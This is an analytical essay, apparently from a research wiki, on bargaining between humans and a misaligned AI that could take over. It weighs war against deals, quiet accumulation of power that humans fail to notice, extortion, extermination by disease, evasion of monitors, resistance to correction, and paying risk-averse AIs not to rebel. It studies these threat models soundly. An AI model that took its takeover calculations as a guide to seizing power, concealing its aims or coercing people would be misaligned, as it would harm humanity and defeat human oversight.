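Competition can turn a short delay into a permanent loss. Christiano argues that going a few days faster gains a society as a whole almost nothing in the long term, but can give one of several rivals a much larger share. For example, two AIs of equal size could each double their industry every month and eventually divide space in proportion to their size. If one spends six months fighting humans and doesn't grow, while the other stays out of the war, the second ends up 64 times as large. The first then gets 1/65 of space, or about 1.5%, instead of half, which is 97% less than it would have had without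 the delay.

The first AI would also lose more by making concessions in such a race. If making room for humans set its growth back by a month, its share would fall from a half to a third. It would still much prefer that to the war, but the loss would no longer be negligible. For this reason, Greenblatt lists an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate among the cases in which a slight concern for humans might not be enough to save them.

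People disagree about whether such a race would happen. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If one did, no rival could overtake it during a war with humans, and it would again lose about one part in five billion of the prize for each year of delay.

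## Whether a deal remains when the AI is almost sure to win

However strong an AI becomes, it can't get more than the whole prize. The formula for the bargaining range overlooks this. It puts the most humans would concede at p + c_H, the AI's chance of winning plus what humans would lose by fighting, and that sum can exceed 1. When it does, humans expect a war to leave them worse off than having nothing, so they would give up the entire prize to avoid one. The range then runs from p − c_A to 1, and its width is

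(1 − p) + c_A.

This is also the most that humans could obtain.

Suppose the AI would win with probability p = 0.99, and fighting would cost it 0.5% of the prize and humans 30%. The AI would accept any share above 98.5%. By the formula, humans would concede up to 129%, which in practice means 100%. Humans could therefore keep at most 1.5% of the prize. One percentage point of that comes from the AI's chance of losing, and the other half point from its losses in fighting. Doubling the humans' losses would not change this limit, because it would only raise the share they would be willing to concede, which is already the whole prize.

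| AI's chance of winning (c_A = 0.005, c_H = 0.3) | AI's share under a deal | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.5% to 90% | 30.5% |
| 80% | 79.5% to 100% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% to 100% | 10.5% |
| 99% | 98.5% to 100% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% to 100% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 99.5% to 100% | 0.5% |

Even an AI that is certain to win would give up something to avoid what it would lose by fighting. The range of deals both sides would accept disappears only if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting.

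### How strong an AI would have to be

In Goldstein's ant-hill comparison, both terms of the formula are zero, so there is nothing to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein also set aside AIs that strong, and they think very few would qualify. Such an AI would need weapons that were cheap to make, devastated people, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for humans to respond, even out of spite. A retreating army sometimes burns its own crops to keep them from the enemy, and humans on the verge of defeat could likewise destroy power stations and chip factories. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI that thought trillions of times faster than people might be strong enough to ignore all this, but they don't assume that every superintelligence would be.

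An engineered disease would come closer to this description than they imply if the AI no longer needed human workers. But it would act slowly, and an epidemic that took weeks to spread would give survivors time to wreck a good deal of equipment.

The threat to burn the crops is strongest when defeat is almost certain. Suppose humans in the 99% example could destroy a tenth of the prize during the war. Doing so would lower their expected winnings by only 0.1% of the prize, because they would probably have lost that tenth anyway, but it would lower the AI's by 9.9%. If the AI believed the threat, the smallest share it would accept would fall from 98.5% to 88.6%. But humans might not carry out the threat once the war had started, particularly if the AI offered to spare people who surrendered. And if the AI wants distant galaxies, humans could not destroy a tenth of the prize by burning things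 on Earth.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans to bees, which people could probably exterminate but gain more by keeping. An AI might likewise preserve humans in case they proved useful later, since it could not easily undo their extinction. This gives it a reason to keep some people alive but not much reason to let them control anything. According to the essay, some versions of the arrangement would resemble domestication.

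### Barnett's case for compromise

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks compromise would usually be better than war, except perhaps when one agent is vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs. He defended this view in April 2024 in the comments on Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which links to a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung argues that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because this would serve a wide range of goals.

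Barnett objects that the same reasoning would predict that large countries try to conquer the world, since their goals differ from their neighbours', yet most of them don't. He thinks social scientists mostly explain this by the cost of war, and less by moral restraint. Simple economic models assume that people care nothing for strangers, and they still predict trade more often than violence. He asks why the prediction should change when one party is an AI.

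Two of his other arguments concern p. The first is that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. Inventing a gun gives someone little power if everybody else has one, and being very intelligent gives an AI little power in a world full of very intelligent AIs. The second is that AIs might not act as a group. It is easy to pick out a set of people who together hold more than 99% of the world's wealth and could in principle seize the rest, but they don't act together.

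Dung replied that his argument concerns an AI that is united, powerful enough to win and wholly indifferent to people. He thinks such an AI would plausibly try to take control, and that it is hard to predict what happens if it is less united or less indifferent. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces a much harder decision.

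Barnett is right that the bargaining model does not require two equally strong sides. But under that model, the weaker side may get very little. In the table above, an AI with a 60% chance of winning might leave humans as much as 40.5% of the prize, and one with a 99.9% chance could leave them at most 0.6%, yet both outcomes count as compromise. Human wars are also weak evidence about an AI that would lose little by winning, because in most of them even the winner lost a lot.

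### Would a superintelligence spare a little sunlight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to spare humanity. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two general reasons: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

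In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against the view that an AI with a whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford that, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

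Yudkowsky also doesn't expect humans to earn the sunlight through trade, because the AI would have to want something that humans could supply more cheaply than anyone else, including any machine it could build. He accepts the principle of comparative advantage, and gives an example in which trade saves the more productive of two countries one hour of work in 26 and the other five hours in 50. But the example starts from the premise that both countries survive. When cars replaced horses, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. European settlers in America often gained more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

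These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would give the sunlight away or sell it for human labour. But how much the AI would give up to avoid a fight is a separate question in the bargaining model. Arnault would spend $77 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing his whole fortune, since his expected loss from that risk is $170,000. Similarly, a risk-neutral AI that wanted all the Sun's energy should leave the gap rather than run even a one-in-a-billion risk of defeat.

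But by the time an AI could enclose the Sun, humans would probably pose no such risk. They would have to obtain the promise earlier, while a fight was still dangerous for the AI, and the AI would have to keep it afterwards. At that earlier stage the AI might own little beyond Earth, so leaving the planet to humans would mean giving up far more than 4.5 ten-billionths of what it controlled.

If the AI cared slightly about people, it would also accept a smaller share of the prize. If it valued leaving humans alone as much as a further share v, the least it would accept would fall by v. Paul Christiano points out, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on protecting nature or honouring gods they doubt exist. When sparing humans takes so few resources, even a tiny preference could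 lead the AI to do it, and a slight preference for a world without people could lead it not to.

### An offer from an AI that is 99.9% sure

Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of taking over the world, and it offers to leave humans 0.05% of everything within reach if they don't resist. Whether accepting is better for humans than fighting depends on what happens in the one case in a thousand when the AI fails.

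If humans win whenever the AI fails, resisting gives them a 0.1% chance of the whole prize, and that chance is worth twice the offer. But some failed takeovers might destroy the world, leaving nothing for anyone. If a fraction g of the failures end this way, resistance is worth 0.1% × (1 − g) to humans. This equals the offer only when g is one half.

| Share of the AI's failures that destroy the world | What humans expect from fighting | Human shares that both sides prefer to fighting | Do humans gain from 0.05%? |
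|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | None | No |
| A quarter | 0.075% | 0.075% to 0.1% | No |
| Half | 0.05% | 0.05% to 0.1% | They break even |
| All | 0 | 0 to 0.1% | Yes |

The AI gains from its own offer in every row, because it would get 99.95% of the prize instead of the 99.9% it would get on average by fighting. In the top row, the extra 0.05% comes entirely from what humans could have expected to get by fighting.

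These figures include only shares of the prize. If humans also valued the lives they would lose in the war at 0.05% or more of the prize, they would do at least as well by accepting the offer, even if no failure destroyed the world. Most people would surely value those lives at far more than that, and many would take a small guaranteed share over a tiny chance of everything. So humans would probably be right to accept, but mainly because the war would kill them. An AI that knew this could offer much less than 0.05%.

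### The cost of keeping a deal

The model has so far treated peace as free. In reality the two sides would have to negotiate a deal and check that each was keeping it, and each would live with the danger of leaving a rival in place. If all this costs a share k of the prize, only 1 − k is left to divide. Once humans expect nothing from a war, a deal is possible only if

k < (1 − p) + c_A.

In the first example, with p = 0.99, the limit is 1.5%. If keeping the peace costs 1%, humans can get no more than 0.5%. If it costs 2%, no division gives the AI as much as it expects from fighting, so there is no deal. The same 2% would hardly matter if the AI had a 60% chance of winning, because the range would then be 30.5% wide. So although the range never quite closes as p approaches 1, at some point a deal may stop being worth the cost of keeping the peace.

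Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, raised this problem in reply to Barnett under Leong's post. He suspects there may be no way of keeping the peace that both sides would trust and that would cost less than a war. Humans would need to know that the AI wouldn't dispossess them later, when it was stronger. Even if the AI proposed a guarantee, humans might be unable to tell whether it was a trick.

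For the AI, a large part of k could be the risk that humans build another superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be easier than building a monitoring system that they could never evade. If humans left free had a 2% chance of creating such an AI, and it took everything from both sides, that risk alone would rule out a deal in the example above.

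Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans, and reduce the chance of serious trouble from them to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter adds that running several AI guards for every person would take little energy compared with what people need to live. If they are right, k might be far smaller than the damage from almost any war, and Soares's point that killing is easier than monitoring would matter much less.

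But these estimates describe a well-established AI. An AI that had only just become able to win would have far fewer resources, while humans would still run laboratories and own chips. Monitoring them would take a much larger share of its resources. Fighting would also be riskier and more damaging for the AI at that stage, so both sides of the inequality would shrink as it grew. Whether a deal remained possible would depend on which side shrank faster, and nobody has good estimates of either.

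Making a deal safe for one side can also make it more dangerous for the other. The AI could protect itself by taking away the chips and laboratories humans would need to build a rival, but humans would then have less power to punish it for breaking its word. Humans might insist on keeping a device that would destroy data centres if the AI attacked. If the device had a 3% chance of going off by mistake and destroying half the prize, the average loss would be 1.5% of the prize, which is the entire range in the example.

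### Taking control without open conflict

Instead of fighting or making a deal, an AI might be able to earn money, take over important work and gain influence until humans could no longer remove it, without starting a conflict they recognised. This would avoid most of the costs of war. It would also weaken the humans' bargaining position, because the AI would reject any deal worth less to it than carrying on quietly.

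Suppose an open war is worth half the prize to the AI. Taking control quietly would cost it 2% of the prize, but there is a 30% chance that humans would notice in time and start the war. The quiet attempt is then worth

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.836.

Humans can therefore get no more than 16.4% in a deal, compared with 50% if war were the AI's only alternative. If humans had a 60% chance of noticing, the quiet attempt would be worth 0.692 to the AI, and they could get up to 30.8%. The damage humans could do in a war improves the deal they can get only if they would notice what the AI was doing and then be willing to fight over it.

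The quiet route is slower than war, but the delay would matter little to a patient AI. Over 30 years, about six billionths of the reachable galaxies would move out of range. Starting a war to save that time would make sense only if it raised the chance of failure by less than about six in a billion. The AI would have more reason to worry that its developers might replace it in the meantime.

Barnett expects something like this to happen lawfully. AIs could become much richer than humans by selling their work, and would then have little to gain from violence. He thinks people might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live very well, though whether such a small share could support everyone is a separate question. Dai is less hopeful. He thinks that even if humans agreed to peace, they would probably soon lose what they had, either all at once or gradually through fraud, persuasion,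 blackmail and theft. He says people who consume much more than they produce have often fared badly in history, and gives landlords after communist revolutions as an example.

Whether people kept their property would then depend on why AIs obeyed the law. Barnett argues that AIs would have reason to obey it because they would need secure property rights themselves. Newer models would eventually overtake each AI, so today's AIs would have reason not to establish a custom of robbing the old and weak. Human societies don't usually seize the savings of people over 80, even though people that age could do little to stop them.

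Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website, that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting that of humans, much as nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs might also inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that both trusted. Humans couldn't take part in such agreements, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of a world full of superintelligences to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. No one could say when the humans in that city would take over, but few people would expect the mice to stay in charge.

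Guive's *The case for AI property rights* argues that property rights could protect humans, but accepts that the argument depends on how many powerful AIs there are. It works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to different rules. A single AI that had surpassed all of civilisation could take everything without alarming any other owner. A group of AIs could also agree to recognise only each other's property, or only that of agents with superhuman skill at coordinating.

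Barnett's comparison with retirement has a further weakness. Working people tolerate pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. An AI that could upgrade itself, or merge with its successor, might never expect to be in the humans' position.

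## What humans would keep under a deal

Humans gain from a deal if it leaves them better off than a war would. A war they expected to lose might leave them with almost nothing, so they could gain from a deal that still left them much worse off than before AI. Similarly, a shopkeeper may prefer paying a gang to having the shop burned down, but was better off before the gang arrived. Suppose people's welfare stood at 100 before AI and a war would cut it to 10 on average. A deal that left them at 30 would give them three times the welfare they could expect from a war, but 70% less than they had before.

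Mohseni's model compares a deal separately with each side's disagreement point and with its baseline, which is what that side would have if the other did not exist. For humans, the baseline is life before AI. Mohseni uses it to test a common hope, that people and AI will remain partners because each needs the other. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for instance, argues that people keep their bargaining power while they remain indispensable. Mohseni doesn't claim that life before AI is a fair standard. People who were as well off as before AI might still get a poor share of what AI had made possible.

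### A model of who ends up better off

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI gets 1 − x. (In Fearon's model, x was the AI's share.) The humans' welfare is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which lets humans reach 0.63 with a smaller share. That share is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before.

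The AI's output depends on whether humans get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they do, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, or output per unit of resources. If they don't, it produces only θκ(1 − x), where θ is its independence. The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × its output + α × the humans' welfare.

The weight α is the AI's alignment, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't care about humans at all to 1 if it cares only about humans.

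If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their former welfare. The AI gets all the resources but has to manage without human help, so it produces θκ. Humans can also impose costs on it, such as wrecked data centres, which reduce its output by a further γκ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in Saklakov's model.)

Take an AI that doesn't care about humans. It produces κ(1 − x) under a deal and κ(θ − γ) without one, so it prefers the deal only if

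x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Humans do better than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. A deal can achieve this and still leave the AI better off than no deal only if x_h is less than (1 − θ) + γ. For a fully independent AI, θ is 1, so x_h must be less than γ. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because it multiplies what the AI gets by the same factor with or without a deal.

The two terms are the sources of human leverage: the output the AI would lose without human help and the damage humans could do. Together they correspond to c_A, the AI's cost of conflict, when the AI is certain to win.

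Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, so that x_h is 10%, and humans could destroy 5% of the AI's potential output. An AI with an independence of 80% would then concede up to 20% + 5% = 25%. A deal that gave humans 15% would raise their welfare to 0.78, 23% higher than before AI.

If the AI's independence were 97%, it would concede at most 3% + 5% = 8%. Even at 8%, the humans' welfare would be only 0.55, or 13% lower than before AI. But they might still be right to accept. If a breakdown would cost them 80% of their former welfare, any share above about 1.4% would be better for them than no deal. Every deal between 1.4% and 8% would therefore suit both sides better than a breakdown, and every one would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. (This assumes that 1% of resources is enough to keep the human workforce going.)

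| AI's independence θ | Damage humans can do γ | Share humans need x_h | Most the AI would concede | Can humans match life before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 25% | Yes |
| 97% | 5% | 10% | 8% | No |
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 5% | No |
| 100% | 5% | 4% | 5% | Yes |
| 100% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% | No |

In the fourth row, only the threat of damage keeps humans above their former level. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

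### Bargaining power

Even if a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Mohseni assumes that the two sides settle on the share that maximises

(humans' gain)^(1 − β) × (AI's gain)^β,

where each gain is the improvement over that side's disagreement point, and β is the AI's bargaining power. Patience, speed and the ability to commit to a demand all raise β. As it approaches 1, humans get only enough to keep them working or to stop them from walking away, whichever is more. In the first example, the AI would be willing to concede 25%, but with all the bargaining power on its side it would give humans about 1.4%. Their welfare would be a fifth of what it was before AI.

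Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that improved on both sides' baselines was possible in 62% of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans accepted such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values tested and are not probabilities. On one illustrative path, where AI gains independence and bargaining power together, humans fall below their former welfare once the AI is about 34% independent, though better deals remain possible until it is 67% independent.

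Competition between AIs for human help can raise the humans' share, but only up to 1 − θ, the value of that help. If the AIs are copies of one model, they may not compete at all. Comparative advantage implies that people can contribute something, but it doesn't remove this limit. People can live as well as they did before AI only if their contribution is worth more than the share they need to do so.

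### Why the humans' threat may shrink

γ is the damage humans can do as a fraction of what the AI could produce. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, γ is 5% for an AI that could produce 100 units and 0.5% for one that could produce 1,000. Unless humans' ability to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output, γ approaches zero.

For a fully independent AI in this example, humans can match their former welfare only if s is greater than κ/5. Resources therefore have to be more than 20 times as productive for humans as before AI (s) when the AI's potential output (κ) is 100, and more than 200 times when it is 1,000. Humans can keep up with a growing AI if their own productivity grows as quickly.

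But γ might not shrink. If the AI expands by building more data centres that are as exposed as the first ones, humans can destroy more of its output. An AI with a 1% risk of losing everything also loses 1% of its output on average, however large that output is. Mohseni's model has no separate odds of winning, so γ would have to include this risk. The threat disappears only if the AI also becomes almost certain to win.

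### Which humans the AI depends on

An AI could depend heavily on human work and still pay most of the workers badly. Suppose it needs maintenance crews and can hire them from either of two identical regions, each with a welfare of 0.2 without a deal. If one region asks for terms worth 0.5, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.4, and the first can then ask for 0.3. They undercut each other until the terms are worth only 0.2. Mohseni shows that this happens however much the AI needs the work.

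An AI's dependence on humans helps only people who control something the AI can't buy elsewhere. ASML, the sole seller of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has a far stronger bargaining position than any group of electricians. The electricians could do better if they all bargained together, but they would have to stop individuals from making separate deals.

In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls computing and its supply chain. The elite stays better off than before until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is 50% independent, and 0.96 when it is 90% independent. The example assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose if talks fail. Those two assumptions account for the entire gap, since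 with the elite's bargaining power and potential losses, ordinary people wouldn't need the AI to be aligned at all at 50% independence. The assumptions are realistic, though, for people whom an AI could easily replace with one another. Similarly, governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

Proposals to keep AI in check by controlling chips and data centres might preserve human leverage, but that leverage would belong to whichever company or government held that control. Everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

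### What people need to live on

A purely self-interested AI has no reason to give humans more than it would lose by exterminating them. If that loss includes the value of their work, this maximum equals Mohseni's limit of (1 − θ) + γ. An AI that no longer needed their work would lose only the effort of killing them and whatever they managed to destroy. Spreading a disease might take far fewer resources than supporting eight billion people indefinitely. Humans could threaten to do more damage, but an AI spread widely enough to survive any attempt to switch it off might also survive their nuclear weapons.

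Land gives a rough idea of how much people need. Bangladesh, the most crowded large country, has 1,350 people per square kilometre, according to Worldometer's *Bangladesh Population (LIVE)*. GeoRank puts the world's population at about 8.27 billion. At Bangladesh's density, everyone would fit into

8.27 billion / 1,350 ≈ 6.1 million km².

What share of the world's land this is depends on which land we count. Our World in Data's *Land Use* (2019) gives a total of 130 million km², using United Nations figures. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) gives 48 million km² of farmland, or 44% of habitable land, which implies a habitable total of about 109 million km².

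| Land counted | Total area | Share needed at Bangladesh's density |
|---|---|---|
| All land, including Antarctica | 149 million km² | 4.1% |
| United Nations total | 130 million km² | 4.7% |
| Habitable land | 109 million km² | 5.6% |

The claim that this would take "over 5%" of the world's land is therefore true only of habitable land. It matters more whether people could live on so little. Bangladesh's population density already takes its fields into account, which cover more than half the country, but few places are as fertile as a river delta. Farms now take up 37% of the world's land. People could manage with much less by giving up meat and dairy, since livestock uses 80% of farmland and, together with fish farming, supplies only 17% of calories. The crops that people eat directly supply the other 83% and take up about 7.7 million km². At the same yields, growing all of humanity's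 calories this way would take about 9.3 million km², or 7% of all land.

People also need metals, fuel and building materials, and they already use nearly everything that mines and quarries produce. An AI that would lose only 5% of Earth's resources by fighting might refuse to leave people enough for even a crowded, vegetarian life.

An AI trying to acquire distant galaxies would lose less by meeting these needs. Suppose its industry doubles every year and its growth depends on how much land it has. Leaving humans 4.7% of the land would set it back about 25 days, and leaving them 37% about eight months. If the AI were certain to win and could kill everyone with less delay than that, it would gain by doing so. An eight-month delay would lose it only about one part in 7.5 billion of everything within reach, so if its risk of losing the war were even slightly higher than that, it would do better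 to leave humans their farms. The cap is therefore most worrying if the AI has near-term goals on Earth, or if it runs practically no risk by fighting.

### If the AI cares about people

When humans have no leverage left, their welfare depends on the AI's alignment. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, Mohseni finds that α must exceed

κ / (κ + u_H′(x_h)),

where u_H′(x_h) is what humans gain from a little more of the resources when they are exactly as well off as before AI. With the formula for welfare given earlier, this gain is s/e. If κ is 100 and s is 10, the required alignment is 0.965. If κ rises to 1,000 and s stays the same, it is 0.996.

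The AI has to be almost perfectly aligned only if its goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI's capability grows, the value it gets from extra resources rises without limit relative to what humans would gain from them. If s rose to 100 along with κ, the required alignment would stay at 0.965. The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff, so only the trend matters. In the trials where AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans had much to lose, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

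AIs' care for humans also has to survive competition among AIs, because an AI that shares its resources grows more slowly than one that keeps them all. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch 30% of selfish AIs and confiscate half the resources of each one they catch. A selfish AI then loses 15% on average, so it grows more slowly than an aligned one. If monitors caught only 15%, it would lose 7.5%, and selfish AIs would gradually take over. Monitoring is less reliable if the monitors are AIs from the same population. In the first case, once more than a third of all AIs were selfish, there would be too few honest monitors to stop selfish AIs from spreading.

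### Could humans do well anyway?

*Growth could mean that supporting people takes only a small share of resources.* Mohseni agrees, but replies that an AI that neither needs, fears nor cares about humans still loses output on everything it leaves them. This reply doesn't require insatiable goals in the strong sense, but it does require that the AI always has some use for more resources, since an AI that had all it wanted would lose nothing by leaving the rest. Growth also reduces how much the AI has to care about people to support them, unless its appetite for resources grows faster than people's needs shrink. People will always need some land, food and energy.

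*An independent AI might leave people alone.* Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm but others have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in the way of anyone's goals today. Mohseni accepts that if an AI takes nothing people have, they keep their former welfare even without a deal. But an AI with insatiable goals would want what people have, and could get it without violence by outbidding them for land and energy. It could also do great damage as a side effect. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that life on Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy.

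Barnett also thinks AI would create so much wealth that even a deal resembling extortion wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, and that they could still have a comfortable retirement. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from growth alone. In the example with an AI that is 97% independent, resources are ten times as productive for humans, but humans still end up worse off because their share is too small. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that war would become less and less risky for AIs while people had less and less to offer. Eventually the AIs might offer only a painless death in exchange for not resisting, and both sides could still prefer that to war. Byrnes adds that extortion could be repeated, with the same AI or another making a larger demand.

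People may also care about more than consumption. Mohseni finds that if they value being able to correct an AI, some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goals aren't insatiable, because correction could stop it from achieving them. An AI with all the bargaining power would accept correction only if it cared enough about people, and it would have to care more if their oversight worked better.

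*Institutions might protect people.* The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live off their property if they and AIs all accept the same law. Mohseni replies that a law restrains a strong party only if that party would lose by breaking it, so the law's protection counts as part of γ and can shrink in the same way. Once humans had lost their leverage, something else would have to enforce the law. That could be another AI, whose own goals would then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment. If AIs remained tools, people would instead have to worry about whoever controlled the AIs. None of these replies depends on AIs having insatiable goals. But a built-in rule against taking people's property is much narrower than caring about their welfare, and developers might be able to instil it in an AI whose alignment was far below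 0.99.

*A tiny share of the universe might be plenty for humans.* *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical AI that asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and offers humans the rest. The proposal calls this far better for humans than a war they would almost certainly lose, though it says such an offer would also mean that efforts to align AI had failed catastrophically. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so humans would get 20 million, or one for every 400 people now alive.

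If people kept only 0.1% of the land on Earth, all of humanity would have to live on 130,000 km², about the area of Bangladesh. A deal would therefore have to give them much more than 0.1% of Earth for as long as they depended on it, even if their share of everything else was tiny. A patient AI could bear that loss. Mohseni's objection still applies if the AI has no reason to make this concession, since it would lose something by giving up even 0.1%. If the AI's goals were insatiable, that loss would matter more to it as it grew more capable.

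## How the AI's attitude to risk changes the price of peace

A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of winning everything values that chance at half the prize. If fighting costs it nothing, humans have to offer more than half to keep the peace. A risk-averse AI would settle for less, and a risk-seeking one, which prefers a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain, would hold out for more.

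Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 10% of the prize. Risk-neutral humans expect 45% from fighting, so they would concede up to 55%. The AI would accept any share it values at least as highly as an even chance of getting 90%.

| How the AI values a share x | Least it would accept | AI's share under a deal | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (risk-seeking) | 63.6% | No deal | None |
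| x (risk-neutral) | 45% | 45% to 55% | 10% |
| √x (risk-averse) | 22.5% | 22.5% to 55% | 32.5% |
| 1 − e^(−10x) (more risk-averse) | 6.9% | 6.9% to 55% | 48.1% |

The odds and the damage are the same in every row. If both sides are risk-neutral, the AI's risk of defeat shifts the range of acceptable deals without widening it. A risk-averse AI would accept a smaller share to avoid that risk, which widens the range. If the humans were equally risk-averse, also valuing a share x at √x, they would concede up to 77.5%.

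### Paying a risk-averse AI

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, June 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes deliberately making AIs risk-averse as a safeguard in case they turn out misaligned. Giving a risk-neutral AI more than half the universe would be ruinous and would put the AI in a good position to seize the rest. The AI also might not believe such a large offer.

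They suggest training AIs to value wealth roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how quickly extra money stops mattering to it. With α = 0.01, the AI values $100 at 0.63, $500 at 0.993 and the entire universe at just under 1. Everything beyond the first $500 adds less than 0.007.

In their main example, an AI with α = 0.01 gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and expects to have nothing if it fails. It gives humans only a 51% chance of paying what they promise. Rebelling is worth 0.5 to the AI, and cooperating for a payment of x is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The two are equal when

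x = 100 × ln(0.51 / 0.01) ≈ 393.

So the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of everything. In general, if p is the AI's chance of winning and q is the chance it gives to receiving the money, humans have to offer more than

(1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about small sums. It is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. But it too would give up an even chance of the universe for a 51% chance of about $3.93 million, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $3.94 million.

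The next table compares these prices with what other AIs would demand, assuming an even chance of victory and no damage from the war.

| AI's attitude to risk | Price if payment is certain | Price if payment has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% of the prize | 98% of the prize |
| Values a share x at √x | 25% of the prize | 96% of the prize |
| α = 0.000001 | $0.69 million | $3.93 million |
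| α = 0.01 | $69 | $393 |

The √x row shows that ordinary risk aversion isn't enough when the AI doubts that humans will pay. An AI with this attitude to risk values extra resources less and less, but a big enough prize can always tempt it. Thornley and MacAskill chose a function with a ceiling, so that beyond a certain point a larger prize adds almost no value.

If the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year, $394 today is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million the same as about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay tens or even thousands of times the lower wage, partly in case they had misjudged the AI's attitude to risk. They think $1,000 a day could still be affordable, because a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more.

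Neither price depends on how large the prize is or how much of it a war would destroy. An AI with α = 0.01 values ten galaxies nearly as much as ten billion, so the chance of ending up with nothing would deter it, but the prospect of ruining most of the galaxies would not. Its bargaining range runs from practically zero to the most that humans would concede.

### When no payment is enough

If the AI thinks it is at least as likely to win as to be paid, the formula has no solution, and even an offer of the whole universe would fail. This is why Thornley and MacAskill don't expect the method to restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. Suppose an AI has a 96% chance of victory and thinks there is a 95% chance that humans will keep their word. It would rebel whatever they promised. An AI that was sure of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of victory were above 99.97%.

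Thornley and MacAskill therefore want to make deals with weaker AIs, or with the same AI earlier in its training, when it might suspect that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. Humans could pay these AIs to reveal any misalignment, or to do safety research that would help with stronger systems later. This assumes that the AIs would believe the promises of payment.

A risk-averse AI might also rebel for security, since a world it controlled would hold fewer threats to its goals. Thornley and MacAskill reply with an example in which an AI faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe for its goals, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling cuts the chance to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of those cases it has $394 to spend on its goals. At α = 0.01, that money makes the catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad. Cooperating therefore leaves a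 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the milder one, which together are slightly less bad than a 10% chance of the full one.

The reply works only if the AI can still use the money when the catastrophe happens. If humans delete the AI and take back its pay, the money does not make the catastrophe any less bad for the AI.

### Small thefts

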